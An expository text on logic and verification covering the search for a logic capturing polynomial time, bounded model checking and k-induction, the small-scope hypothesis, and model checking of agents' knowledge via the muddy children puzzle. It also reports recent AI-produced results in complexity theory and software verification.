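No algorithm can decide whether a sentence's truth depends on the order. Take any first-order sentence φ that doesn't use Fragile or the order, and consider "φ, and the first object is fragile". If φ has a finite model with at least two objects, we can make exactly one of them fragile, and the truth of the new sentence then depends on which object comes first. If φ has no such model, the order makes no difference. Since one-object models can be checked directly, an algorithm that detected dependence on the order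 would also decide whether φ has a finite model, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem shows is impossible.

### The search for a logic for polynomial time

Gurevich asked in 1988 whether any logic captures P on all finite structures, ordered or not, and conjectured that none does. *Towards Capturing PTIME with no Counting Construct (but with a Choice Operator)* (2021) gives two conditions for such a logic. A computable function must turn each sentence into a polynomial-time machine that recognises the sentence's models, and every property in P must have a sentence that defines it. An algorithm must also be able to decide whether a given text is a sentence of the logic. This condition excludes the obvious candidate, the order-independent sentences of fixed-point logic.

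A proof of Gurevich's conjecture would also prove that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, existential second-order logic would capture P by Fagin's theorem.

Since fixed-point logic cannot express evenness, researchers first added counting. Bodirsky and Grzywaczyk (2026), in *Finite-on-Top-of-Temporal CSPs in Fixed-Point Logic*, distinguish two steps. If the logic can use the numbers from 0 to n as an ordered second domain, it can express that the total number of objects is even. To express that the number of fragile objects is even, it also needs terms that count the objects satisfying a formula. Martin Grohe showed that fixed-point logic with both additions captures P on every class of graphs that excludes a minor, including the class of floor plans without crossings.

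In 1992 Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman proved that fixed-point logic with counting does not capture P on all graphs. Their construction can be described as a puzzle about gates. Four junctions are connected by six corridors, one between each pair. Each corridor has two gates, and exactly one of them must be open. Three corridors meet at each junction, so there are eight possible combinations of open gates there, of which four are allowed.

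We can imagine that one gate on each corridor is red, although the record doesn't include colours. In the sound layout, every junction allows the combinations with an even number of red gates. In the faulty layout, one junction allows the odd combinations instead. Can the operator set the gates so that every junction has an allowed combination?

The sound layout has eight solutions, one of which is to open the gates that are not red. The faulty layout has none, because it needs an even number of open red gates at three junctions and an odd number at the fourth, which add up to an odd total. But the total must be even, since adding up the counts at all four junctions includes each open red gate twice, once for each end of its corridor.

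An algorithm can solve such puzzles of any size in polynomial time by treating them as linear equations modulo 2. Counting logic can't, because the fault has no fixed location. Swapping the imagined colours on a corridor between the faulty junction and a neighbour moves the fault to the neighbour without changing the record. A sentence with K variables can refer to only K objects at a time, and in a large, well-connected layout the fault can always lie outside those objects. *Two Primes Suffice for Definable Graph Canonisation* (Goenka and Thakkar, 2026) uses a generalisation of this construction to any prime modulus. It cites a result that, for every K, sound and faulty versions of a sufficiently large layout satisfy the same counting sentences with K variables. This holds even if the record gives every junction and corridor a number, so that only the two gates on each corridor lack an order.

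Rank logic, which adds operators from linear algebra, can solve this puzzle, but Moritz Lichter showed in 2021 that it does not capture P either. Andreas Blass, Gurevich and Saharon Shelah had proposed another candidate, choiceless polynomial time, in 1999. In *Choiceless Polynomial Time with Witnessed Symmetric Choice* (2022), Lichter and Schweitzer called it the only remaining promising candidate.

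An ordinary algorithm can pick any crate it hasn't handled yet and continue from there. A choiceless program must treat indistinguishable crates alike, so it pursues every possibility in parallel. Its working data can be sets of objects, sets of such sets, and so on. A polynomial limit on the number of steps and sets keeps the program within P. The limit also prevents it from trying every order of the objects, since even 20 objects can be ordered in more than 10¹⁸ ways.

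Dawar, Richerby and Rossman (2006), in *Choiceless polynomial time, counting and the Cai-Fürer-Immerman graphs*, gave a choiceless program that solves the Cai–Fürer–Immerman puzzle using sets with no fixed limit on how deeply they are nested. They proved that any choiceless program for the puzzle needs such sets, even if it can count.

Choiceless polynomial time with counting is no longer a candidate for a logic that captures P. In October 2026 OpenAI published a large collection of results by an internal model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One entry in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) is titled "Separating choiceless counting from polynomial time and witnessed choice". The separation from polynomial time means that some property in P has no choiceless program, even with counting. Gurevich's question remains open, because another logic may still capture P.

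Witnessed choice relaxes the ban on choosing. A program may pick one object from a set if it also supplies symmetries of the structure that prove the objects in the set are interchangeable. *Witnessed Symmetric Choice and Interpretations in Fixed-Point Logic with Counting* (2022) explains that the program has to supply the symmetries because checking them takes polynomial time, but no one knows whether an algorithm can always determine in polynomial time, without being given them, that the objects are interchangeable. Lichter and Schweitzer added witnessed choice to choiceless polynomial time and showed that the extended logic captures P on every class of structures where it can define whether two structures are isomorphic (the same up to renaming).

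Another approach is to define an ordered copy of the structure that doesn't depend on how the objects are named. The Immerman–Vardi theorem then applies to the copy. Goenka and Thakkar do this for all graphs, using a logic that counts the relations satisfying a formula, modulo two different primes. Such counts distinguish the two gate layouts, since 8 and 0 differ modulo 3. Their method computes the copy in polynomial time only with an oracle, a hypothetical device that gives the number of solutions to a circuit modulo a prime, so it doesn't yield a logic for P.

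### P versus NP as a question about definability

The theorems of Fagin, Immerman and Vardi imply that P equals NP exactly when fixed-point logic can express, on ordered structures, everything that existential second-order logic can. Because the requirement that three bays be enough for the stock is NP-complete, that requirement alone settles the question: P equals NP exactly when some fixed-point sentence expresses it on ordered structures.

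This question is still open. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, and Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brings a solution closer. In November, he predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a solution will require new techniques that AI won't find on its own. Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games are hard to use here because an order gives every object its own position, and Duplicator has to match those positions too.

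There are two ways to state questions of this kind without an order. One is to compare logics on unordered finite structures, where Serge Abiteboul and Victor Vianu proved that inflationary and partial fixed points have the same expressive power exactly when P = PSPACE. The other, which Bruse and Lange follow, is to consider only bisimulation-invariant properties. These depend on a state's labels and on which kinds of state the system can reach from it, step by step, but not on how many identical copies of a state there are. For example, "the robot can reach an exit from here" is bisimulation-invariant, but "the number of crates is even" is not.

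Martin Otto proved that the polyadic μ-calculus, a logic that combines fixed points with statements about possible next steps, expresses exactly the bisimulation-invariant properties in P. So the lack of a known logic for P is no obstacle for a verifier when a requirement concerns only the robot's possible behaviour, as requirements in the standard temporal logics do. Bruse and Lange show that P = NP if and only if every bisimulation-invariant property in NP is also in P.

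## Bounded model checking and what a bound proves

A transition system is a structure with states, the possible next states of each, one or more initial states, and labels for the facts that hold at each state. A run is an endless sequence of states that starts at an initial state and always moves to a possible next state. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. G p means p holds at every state of the run, F p means p holds at some state, and a system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier over runs in front of each of these operators, A for "all runs" and E for "at least one run". AG EF Docked therefore means that, whatever the robot has done so far, it can still get back to the dock. LTL can't express this, because a single run doesn't include the other moves the robot could have made.

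A model checker can evaluate such formulas by visiting every state, but 20 items in 50 places have 50²⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁴. Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced bounded model checking in 1999 to avoid visiting them all. Their method encodes "there is a run of k steps that violates the requirement" as a propositional formula and uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for variable values that make the formula true.

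### From a run to a propositional formula

Suppose several robots move 20 items between 50 places, each with room for one item. The items start in 20 different places. In each step, an item may move along one link if its destination is empty when the step begins. Two items must never be in the same place.

Let the variable At(i, p, t) be true when item i is at place p after t steps. Each state takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 variables, and a run of 30 steps has 31 states, so the whole run takes 31,000. The links need no variables because the layout is fixed. The formula has this form:

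I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (V(s₀) ∨ V(s₁) ∨ … ∨ V(sₖ))

Here sₜ stands for the 1,000 variables at time t. The formula I describes the initial state, T(s, s′) is true when s′ can follow s, and V is true at a state that violates the requirement. The k copies of T express the same rule with different variables.

Most SAT solvers expect a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or". Since the places are known, a ∀ over places becomes one clause per place and an ∃ becomes a long "or". The rules of the example turn into these clauses:

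- Every item is somewhere: At(i, p₁, t) ∨ … ∨ At(i, p₅₀, t). This gives 20 clauses per state.
- Nothing is in two places: ¬At(i, p, t) ∨ ¬At(i, q, t) for every two places p and q. This gives 24,500 clauses per state.
- Items arrive only along links: ¬At(i, p, t+1) ∨ At(i, p, t) ∨ At(i, q₁, t) ∨ At(i, q₂, t) ∨ …, where q₁, q₂ and so on are the places with a link to p. This gives 1,000 clauses per step.
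- The destination was empty: ¬At(i, p, t+1) ∨ At(i, p, t) ∨ ¬At(j, p, t) for every other item j. This gives 19,000 clauses per step.

For 30 steps, that makes about 1.4 million clauses, which solvers can often handle. Kacprzak, Lomuscio and Penczek, in *From bounded to unbounded model checking for temporal epistemic logic*, number the possible local states in binary instead. Six bits are enough to identify one of 50 places, so the example would need only 120 variables per state, but the clauses would be more complicated.

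*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes the usual procedure, which starts with a bound of 0 and raises it until a violation appears. In the example, this can happen at k = 1 if two items start next to the same empty place. Both may move into it in the same step, because the place was empty when each robot checked. The solver's values for the variables describe the run, so a designer can see which items collided and where.

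A violation of F p is harder to represent, because it is an endless run on which p never holds. In a finite system, such a run must revisit a state, so the verifier only needs to look for a run that ends in a loop. It replaces the last part of the formula with the conditions that p is false at all k + 1 states and that the last state has a transition back to one of them. This kind of violation would occur if a robot circled the aisles forever without delivering its crate.

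CTL requirements can need more than one run. For example, AG (Ordered → AF Delivered) requires every order to lead to a delivery. A violation consists of a run that reaches an order and a second run, starting from that state, on which the delivery never happens. Under Kacprzak and colleagues' rules for counting runs, two runs are enough, which doubles the number of variables. Their method doesn't work for AG EF Docked, because a violation would be a state from which no run leads to the dock, and a finite selection of runs can't establish that. For requirements that bounded search can't handle, Kacprzak and colleagues use Kenneth McMillan's unbounded model checking, which also relies on SAT techniques but computes fixed points over the whole set of states.

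### How hard the formulas are

There are 2³¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign values to 31,000 variables. Modern solvers avoid trying most of them by using conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver picks a value for one variable, derives the values the clauses then force, and repeats until it satisfies every clause or reaches a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a clause that excludes that combination, and undoes some of its choices. One learned clause can rule out an enormous number of assignments, but nobody can guarantee in advance that a given formula will be easy to solve.

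In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables or negated variables per clause. The hypothesis is that for some constant c > 0, every solver for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm works for any fixed limit on clause length and also counts the satisfying assignments. Its running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)), times a polynomial in the size of the formula. This exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c satisfies the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm on 16 October with no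 human input. Both companies' systems also produced proofs in Lean, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days.

The improvement makes no difference at the input sizes verifiers handle. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1 in the O, the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 1 for n = 31,000, so the algorithm saves nothing over trying every assignment. The factor falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider does the exact calculation with the parameters in OpenAI's paper and finds that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

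Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL in practice, so there is no reason to change the solvers in bounded model checkers. The effect on theory is larger, because many proofs that other problems are hard assumed the hypothesis. Even in theory, the speed-up doesn't extend to every problem in NP. The best known algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT introduces too many variables.

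### A limit on steps and a limit on objects

Suppose the designer prevents the collisions by allowing only one item to move per step, and the solver then finds that the formula for 30 steps is unsatisfiable. This proves that no collision happens within 30 steps in this building, with these 20 items in these starting places. It does not rule out a collision at step 31, or one in a warehouse with a different layout or a twenty-first item.

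Finite-model finders limit the number of objects instead of the number of steps. The best known is Alloy, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues developed at MIT. Its users write rules in an extension of first-order logic and choose a scope, the largest number of objects of each kind that the search should consider. Alloy then translates the search for a counterexample into SAT. The layout can now be one of the unknowns. With a variable Link(p, q) for each of the 2,500 pairs of places, a single formula covers all 2²⁵⁰⁰ layouts of 50 places. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rule holds in all of these layouts.

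| Limit on | Typical tool | What "no violation found" proves | What can remove the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Bounded model checker | No run of this system goes wrong in its first k steps | A completeness threshold, induction or an invariant |
| Objects | Finite-model finder | The rule holds in every structure within the scope | A bound on model size, as in EPR, or a cut-off |

The two limits are independent. Alloy has had temporal operators since version 6, so a user can easily work under both limits at once. If the user removes the limit on steps, the result still covers only small warehouses.

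### From a bounded search to a proof

A completeness threshold is a number of steps large enough that finding no violation within it proves there is none at all. For a requirement of the form G p, the diameter of the transition system is a threshold. The diameter is the greatest number of steps needed to get from any state to another state reachable from it. If a violation is reachable, the shortest path to it is no longer than the diameter, so a search to that depth finds it.

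The diameter may be too small a bound for F p, because a violation is a loop rather than a single state. Biere and colleagues therefore used the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. A run that avoids p forever must eventually repeat a state. The bounded search looks for the part of the run up to the first repetition, which is a path without repeated states followed by a transition that closes the loop.

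The recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter, since a shortest path never repeats a state, but it can be exponentially larger. If a state consists of 30 bits and any state can follow any other, the diameter is 1, but a path can pass through all 2³⁰ states before repeating one, so the recurrence diameter is over a billion. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) points out that no smaller thresholds for G p and F p can be expressed in terms of these two numbers alone.

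Thresholds are also hard to compute. Exact algorithms for the diameter take more than quadratic time in the number of states, according to *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020), and the warehouse has about 10³⁴ states. Computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even given a complete list of states and transitions. When rules describe the system, it is NEXPTIME-hard, as *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) reports. A verifier can avoid computing the recurrence diameter in advance by using the solver to check at each k whether there is a path of k steps with no repeated state. The search has gone deep enough when no such path exists.

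*Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) describes computing the threshold for arbitrary LTL formulas as an open problem. The paper gives a bound for one kind of system, schedules in which each event happens a fixed time after the last of the events it waits for. An example would be a fleet of robots that hand crates to one another in a fixed pattern. If every event depends on every other, directly or indirectly, the schedule eventually settles into a repeating pattern. The method constructs an abstract version of the schedule. The number of steps before the repetition starts, plus its period, is a threshold for every LTL formula about that abstract version.

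### A robot that counts

A very simple system can have an exponential threshold. Suppose a robot looks after a row of n bays, which are all empty at first. In each round it finds the first empty bay, puts a crate in it and clears every bay before that one. With three bays, writing 1 for a full bay, the row goes through these states:

000, 100, 010, 110, 001, 101, 011, 111

The robot is counting in binary, with the lowest digit on the left. A row of n bays first fills up after 2ⁿ − 1 rounds. For 30 bays that is 1,073,741,823 rounds, or about 2,000 years at one round a minute. If the requirement is that the row never fills up, a bounded search finds no violation until it reaches that depth. The rule is short and each state takes only 30 variables, but the formula for the full depth would have about 32 billion.

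Bounded model checking can work much better on distributed algorithms. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) describes a procedure that computes the diameter of algorithms in which computers exchange messages in rounds and react to how many they have received. The synchronous algorithms in the literature had diameters between 1 and 8, so a search of at most eight steps was complete. The procedure treats the number of computers as an unknown, which also removes the limit on the number of objects. But it may not halt, because an algorithm may have no bounded diameter.

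### Induction and invariants

A proof by induction can cover runs of every length without a threshold. In the repaired warehouse, where one item moves at a time and only into an empty place, the solver first checks whether any two items start in the same place. It then checks whether a single step can lead from a state with all items in different places to a state with two in the same place. It finds that neither is possible, so no two items are ever in the same place. The second check involves only two states and 2,000 variables, compared with the 31,000 variables needed to cover 30 steps.

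Induction fails when some state satisfies the requirement and leads to a violation, even if no run ever reaches that state. k-induction gets around many such cases by considering k states in a row:

1. No run from an initial state violates the requirement in its first k states.
2. No sequence of k states that all satisfy the requirement leads to a violation in the next step, whether or not a run can reach the sequence.

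Suppose both conditions hold and some run violates the requirement. By condition 1, the first violation comes after at least k states that satisfy the requirement, but condition 2 rules that out. Larger values of k help because an unreachable state that leads to a violation may have no predecessors, or only predecessors that already violate the requirement. If the verifier also requires the k states to be distinct, the method eventually proves any true requirement of the form G p, because every endless path in a finite system repeats a state.

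That may still take far too long. Suppose bay 1 in the row of 30 is broken, so the robot leaves it empty and counts with the other 29. The row can then never fill up. But if bay 1 were full, the robot could go through more than half a billion different states before the row was full, so condition 2 fails for every k below 2²⁹.

Proving the stronger claim "bay 1 is empty" solves the problem immediately. It is true at the start, every round preserves it, and it implies that the row isn't full. A claim that is true at the start and that every step preserves is called an inductive invariant. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* describes designers using the model checker's counterexamples to choose these invariants. Here the counterexample would be a state in which every bay except bay 2 is full, and a person who sees it will notice that bay 1 can't be full.

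IC3, an algorithm Aaron Bradley published in 2011, looks for invariants automatically. When it finds a state that leads to a violation, it tries to prove that the state is unreachable. If it succeeds, it drops as many details from the state's description as it can without breaking the proof, which excludes many states at once. In the example, it can drop everything except "bay 1 is full". IC3 keeps a list of these exclusions for each number of steps and stops when two successive lists agree, because the remaining states then form an inductive invariant.

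Deciding whether a system described by propositional rules can reach a violation is PSPACE-complete, so no method is fast on all such systems unless P = PSPACE. Invariants also have to be short enough to find and check. When they are, the proof covers any number of steps, and an invariant that doesn't depend on the number of items can remove the limit on objects too. For example, the argument that no two items share a place works for any number of items and places, because moving a single item into an empty place can't cause a collision.

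### The small-scope hypothesis

Many verifiers who use Alloy never prove anything about larger structures. They rely on what Jackson called the small-scope hypothesis, that most errors show up in small instances. The collision between items, for example, needs only two items, three places and one step.

Three studies of real software found that small cases were enough to expose most of the errors they examined. In 2003 Alexandr Andoni, Dumitru Daniliuc, Sarfraz Khurshid and Darko Marinov planted small errors in implementations of data structures, including some from Java's standard library, and caught almost all of them by running each program on all inputs up to a small size. Shan Lu and colleagues examined 105 real concurrency bugs in 2008 and found that 96% could be reproduced by controlling the order of events in two threads. In 2014 Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures that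 users had reported in five distributed systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Three computers were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures, and three input events were enough for 90%.

Yuan's figures are the most convincing of these because the failures happened in use. Developers usually test on a few computers, so we would expect the errors they miss to need many computers, but very few did. But people may be less likely to report or diagnose an error that appears only on very large systems. The figures also concern the number of computers rather than the amount of data, so they don't justify a limit on the number of items in a warehouse.

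A more basic objection is that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no computable function of a rule's length gives a scope large enough to test every rule. The hypothesis therefore can't be a theorem about all first-order rules. It can still be true of the errors people tend to make, since nobody deliberately writes warehouse rules that simulate a long-running Turing machine.

Some ordinary errors, however, appear only in large instances. A robot that stores the number of items in one byte works correctly up to 255 items and fails at 256, so a search with a scope of ten will miss the fault. The error in the robot that counts with its bays needs many steps rather than many objects. The three studies also examined code that people wrote, and an AI agent that generates its own rules or plans may make different mistakes. For sentences in EPR and other fragments with a computable bound on model size,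 a verifier can search up to that bound and doesn't need the hypothesis.

### Bounded guarantees for 123 software libraries

A guarantee can have a limit even when it does not come from a bounded search. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that such verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects.

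The proofs started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 such programs, that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no test could cover them all. Claude instead wrote general proofs, about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

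The result covers only specific ways of calling each library, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and its Linux environment. It doesn't cover faults in a real processor that the model leaves out. The 64 MB limit restricts the size of the input, much as a scope restricts the number of objects.

A user can enforce a limit of this kind. If a program correctly rejects every input of 64 MB or more, it stays within the range that the proof covers. A warehouse operator can do the same by refusing a twenty-first item. Even a limit of 30 steps can be enough if the robots stop after 30 steps and somebody returns every item to its starting place.

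## Checking an agent's beliefs

A robot can hold its beliefs as a set of sentences, such as "the vase is on the shelf or at the dock" and "nothing fragile is at the dock", and add sentences as it learns more. Or it can hold them as one finite structure, such as a stock record, and believe whatever is true in that structure. A verifier has to check different things in the two cases.

When the beliefs are sentences, the verifier first checks that they are consistent, meaning that some structure makes them all true. An inconsistent set implies every sentence, so its consequences are uninformative. The verifier then checks whether a given conclusion follows. For example, the two sentences above imply that the vase is on the shelf if it is fragile. Both checks are satisfiability questions, so they are undecidable for first-order sentences in general, and the computing resources they need vary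 enormously among the decidable fragments.

With a structure, the beliefs cannot contradict one another, because every sentence is either true or false in it. They can still be wrong about the building or break a layout rule. Checking a belief or a rule is model checking, which always gives an answer. (Numerical degrees of belief need other methods.)

### The case for structures

In 1991 Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi published a manifesto in favour of model checking. *An Operational Semantics for Knowledge Bases* (Fagin et al., 1994) describes the standard approach in AI at the time, which represented an agent's knowledge as a collection of formulas and held that the agent knew whatever was provable from them. Halpern and Vardi argued that it may be more useful to represent the knowledge as a semantic model and check whether a formula is true in it. The main task is then to find the right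 model, and no theorem proving is necessary.

Their case rests largely on how much computation is needed. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of the textbook cited earlier for Kripke structures, gives a simple algorithm for checking a formula in a finite structure. The algorithm lists the parts of the formula from shortest to longest and labels each world with the parts that are true there. A world gets the label Kᵢψ if every world that agent i cannot rule out there already has the label ψ. Each part takes one pass through the worlds and links, so the total time is proportional to the size of the structure times the length of the formula. By contrast, deciding whether one such formula follows from another is PSPACE-complete when there are several agents.

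A structure also determines what an agent does not know. In the three-world example with the vase and the tag reader, robot 1 cannot tell world s from world t, so at s it doesn't know where the vase is. If a set of sentences describes the situation instead, whoever writes them has to add robot 1's ignorance as a premise, because failing to derive that robot 1 knows where the vase is doesn't prove that it doesn't know.

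### Three muddy children

The standard example of this method is a puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if they are muddy. The children reason perfectly, and they answer truthfully and simultaneously.

With three children there are eight worlds, which we can write as 000 to 111. At 110, for example, children 1 and 2 are muddy and child 3 is clean. A child cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in that child's own digit, so the links form the edges of a cube. Each public statement removes the worlds where it is false:

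| Statement | Worlds it removes | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All eight |
| "At least one of you is muddy" | 000 | The other seven |
| All answer "no" | 100, 010, 001 | 110, 101, 011, 111 |
| All answer "no" again | 110, 101, 011 | 111 |

The first "no" removes 100. In that world, child 1 would have known the answer, because the father had already excluded 000, the only other world child 1 could have considered possible.

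Now suppose the actual world is 110. Child 1 sees one muddy forehead and considers 110 and 010 possible. The first round of "no" rules out 010, so child 1 answers "yes" to the second question, and so does child 2 by the same reasoning. Child 3 considers 110 and 111 possible. At 111 everyone would have said "no" twice, so child 3 can infer from the two "yes" answers that his or her forehead is clean.

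At 110 all three children can see mud, so they know that somebody is muddy before the father says so. But child 1 doesn't know that child 2 knows it, because child 1 considers 010 possible, and at 010 child 2 would consider 000 possible. Let Eφ mean that everyone knows φ, and let Eᵏφ be φ with k copies of E in front. Common knowledge, Cφ, means that φ is true at every world reachable by a chain of links. If p is "somebody is muddy" and k children are muddy, then before the father speaks Eᵏ⁻¹p is true and Eᵏp is false, because 000 is exactly k links away.

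The father's announcement makes p common knowledge. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) points out that he could not achieve this by telling each child p privately. Without the announcement, the children never find out whether they are muddy, because each child is unsure at all eight worlds and the answer "no" therefore rules none of them out.

Dynamic epistemic logic turns this procedure into a general method. To update a structure after a public announcement, a program evaluates the announced sentence at every world and deletes the worlds where it is false. Private messages can add worlds instead. If the father may have whispered to child 1 and the others can't tell whether he did, each of the eight worlds splits into one with the whisper and one without. Ten such messages could multiply the number of worlds by 1,024. Guillaume Aucher and François Schwarzentruber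 proved in 2013 that checking what agents know after a given list of such events is PSPACE-complete. (Choosing messages that will bring about a desired belief is a planning problem.)

### Too many worlds to list

With n children there are 2ⁿ worlds and n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ links. Twenty children give about a million worlds and ten million links, which a laptop can handle, but a hundred children give about 10³⁰ worlds. Artemov (2022) observes in *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* that the length of a logical description of the puzzle grows only as n². An algorithm that runs in time linear in the size of the structure can therefore take time exponential in the length of the description. Much of the advantage that Halpern and Vardi claimed depends on a structure of manageable size.

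Symbolic model checkers avoid listing the worlds. Many store a set of worlds as a binary decision diagram, which is a flow chart that tests one variable at a time, in a fixed order, and merges branches when the remaining tests would give the same results. After j rounds of "no", the remaining worlds are those with more than j muddy children. To recognise them, the diagram only has to track the number of muddy children counted so far, so about 5,000 nodes are enough for a hundred children.

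The program can also compute knowledge without listing worlds. Let θ be the formula that describes the remaining worlds. Child i knows φ at a remaining world exactly when θ → φ is true there and stays true if child i's own digit changes. The program therefore substitutes 0 and then 1 for that digit in θ → φ and joins the two results with "and". SMCDEL, a model checker by Johan van Benthem, Jan van Eijck, Malvin Gattinger and Kaile Su, works this way. For systems that change over time, decision diagrams had by 1990 raised the number of states model checkers could handle from thousands to more than 10²⁰, and refinements soon raised it past 10¹⁰⁰ for some examples.

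The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its variables. Suppose a robot knows only that 20 items are somewhere in 50 places, with at most one item per place. If the diagram tests the items one by one, then after 19 items it has to distinguish all of the roughly 30 trillion possible sets of 19 occupied places, because the set determines where the last item can be. If it tests the places one by one, it only has to record which items have been found and whether the current place is full, which takes at most about two million nodes per variable. Some functions have no good order. For example, Randal Bryant proved that the middle digit of the product of two binary numbers needs an exponentially large diagram in every order.

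No other symbolic representation can be fast in all cases unless P = PSPACE, because nested knowledge operators can work like the alternating quantifiers that make first-order model checking PSPACE-complete in combined complexity. If there is a row of switches and each agent i sees all of them except switch i, then Kᵢφ is true when φ holds for both settings of switch i, and ¬Kᵢ¬φ is true when φ holds for at least one. When a formula describes the worlds, model checking therefore has the same worst-case complexity as the theorem proving that it was meant to replace.

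### Who supplies the structure?

The designer also has to decide which worlds to include in the structure. Suppose the designer learns that the vase is on the shelf, that robot 2 can see it, and that robot 1 doesn't know where it is. An obvious structure has two worlds, one with the vase on the shelf and one with it at the dock, which robot 2 can distinguish but robot 1 can't. In this structure, robot 2 knows that robot 1 doesn't know where the vase is. But the three-world structure with the tag reader fits the same description, and there robot 2 doesn't know whether robot 1 knows the vase's location. By choosing the smaller structure, the designer gives robot 2 a belief that the description doesn't support.

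Artemov calls a structure and a world in it an exact model of a description if the sentences true at that world are exactly those derivable from the description. He proves that a consistent description has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete, meaning that it implies every sentence or its negation. The description of the muddy children puzzle is complete once we specify who is muddy, and the cube is its exact model. Artemov regards the puzzle as a lucky exception and argues that most descriptions of what agents know are incomplete.

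In one of Artemov's variants, the father announces that exactly k children are muddy, and the description doesn't specify whether the children already knew if their own foreheads were muddy. This description has no exact model, but a short proof shows that every child now knows, because a child who sees k muddy foreheads must be clean and one who sees k − 1 must be muddy. The proof works for any number of children and doesn't use possible worlds.

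Even when an exact model exists, it may be too large to use. There are more than 10²⁴ ways to deal poker hands to four players from a 52-card pack, but the players reason from a short list of rules. Twenty short sentences can likewise describe the robot that has lost track of 20 items, though its structure has 10²⁰ worlds. Moore (1982) had already argued that probably only systems based on logic and deduction can handle incomplete knowledge of a situation.

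The standard solution of the puzzle also assumes that the children have common knowledge of the cube. Artemov remarks that the solution actually describes robots programmed to reason about that structure. This objection matters less for a warehouse fleet than for children, because a manufacturer can install the same structure in every robot. But it matters again when robots from two manufacturers have to work together.

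A structure is better when the record is nearly complete and the verifier has many questions about it, while sentences are better when a few rules leave much open. A verifier can also combine the two by proving once that a structure is exact for the description and then using model checking.

### Axioms and finite models

If the beliefs are sentences about knowledge, the verifier needs a proof system or a decision procedure for them. The usual axioms for a perfect reasoner, for each agent i, are:

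- Distribution: (Kᵢφ ∧ Kᵢ(φ → ψ)) → Kᵢψ.
- Knowledge: Kᵢφ → φ.
- Positive introspection: Kᵢφ → KᵢKᵢφ.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kᵢφ → Kᵢ¬Kᵢφ.

These axioms, together with the propositional tautologies and two rules, form the system S5ₙ for n agents. One rule derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The other derives Kᵢφ once φ has a proof, so agents know everything provable. To model beliefs that may be false, logicians replace the Knowledge axiom with the weaker requirement that no agent believes a contradiction, which gives the system KD45ₙ.

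Both systems are complete. To prove this, we take a formula φ whose negation has no proof and build a structure where φ is true at some world. The worlds are the consistent ways of declaring each part of φ true or false. For φ = K₁p the parts are p and K₁p, and there are three consistent combinations in S5:

- p and K₁p are both true.
- p is true and K₁p is false.
- p and K₁p are both false.

The Knowledge axiom excludes the remaining combination, which contains K₁p but not p. We then link two worlds for agent 1 if they contain the same claims about what agent 1 knows. The first combination, which contains both p and K₁p, is linked only to itself, so p is true at every world the agent considers possible there, and K₁p is therefore true. The other two combinations are linked to each other, and because p is false at one of them, K₁p is false at both.

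*Completeness and Complexity* shows that this construction works in general and never needs more than 2^|φ| worlds, where |φ| is the length of φ. The logic therefore has the finite model property with a computable bound, which makes it decidable. Trakhtenbrot's theorem doesn't apply because formulas about knowledge can refer to other worlds only through an agent's links, so they can't describe the run of an arbitrary Turing machine.

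With a single agent, |φ| worlds are enough to satisfy any satisfiable formula φ. We can keep the actual world and, for each false claim K₁ψ in φ, one world where ψ is false, and delete the rest. Satisfiability is then NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic.

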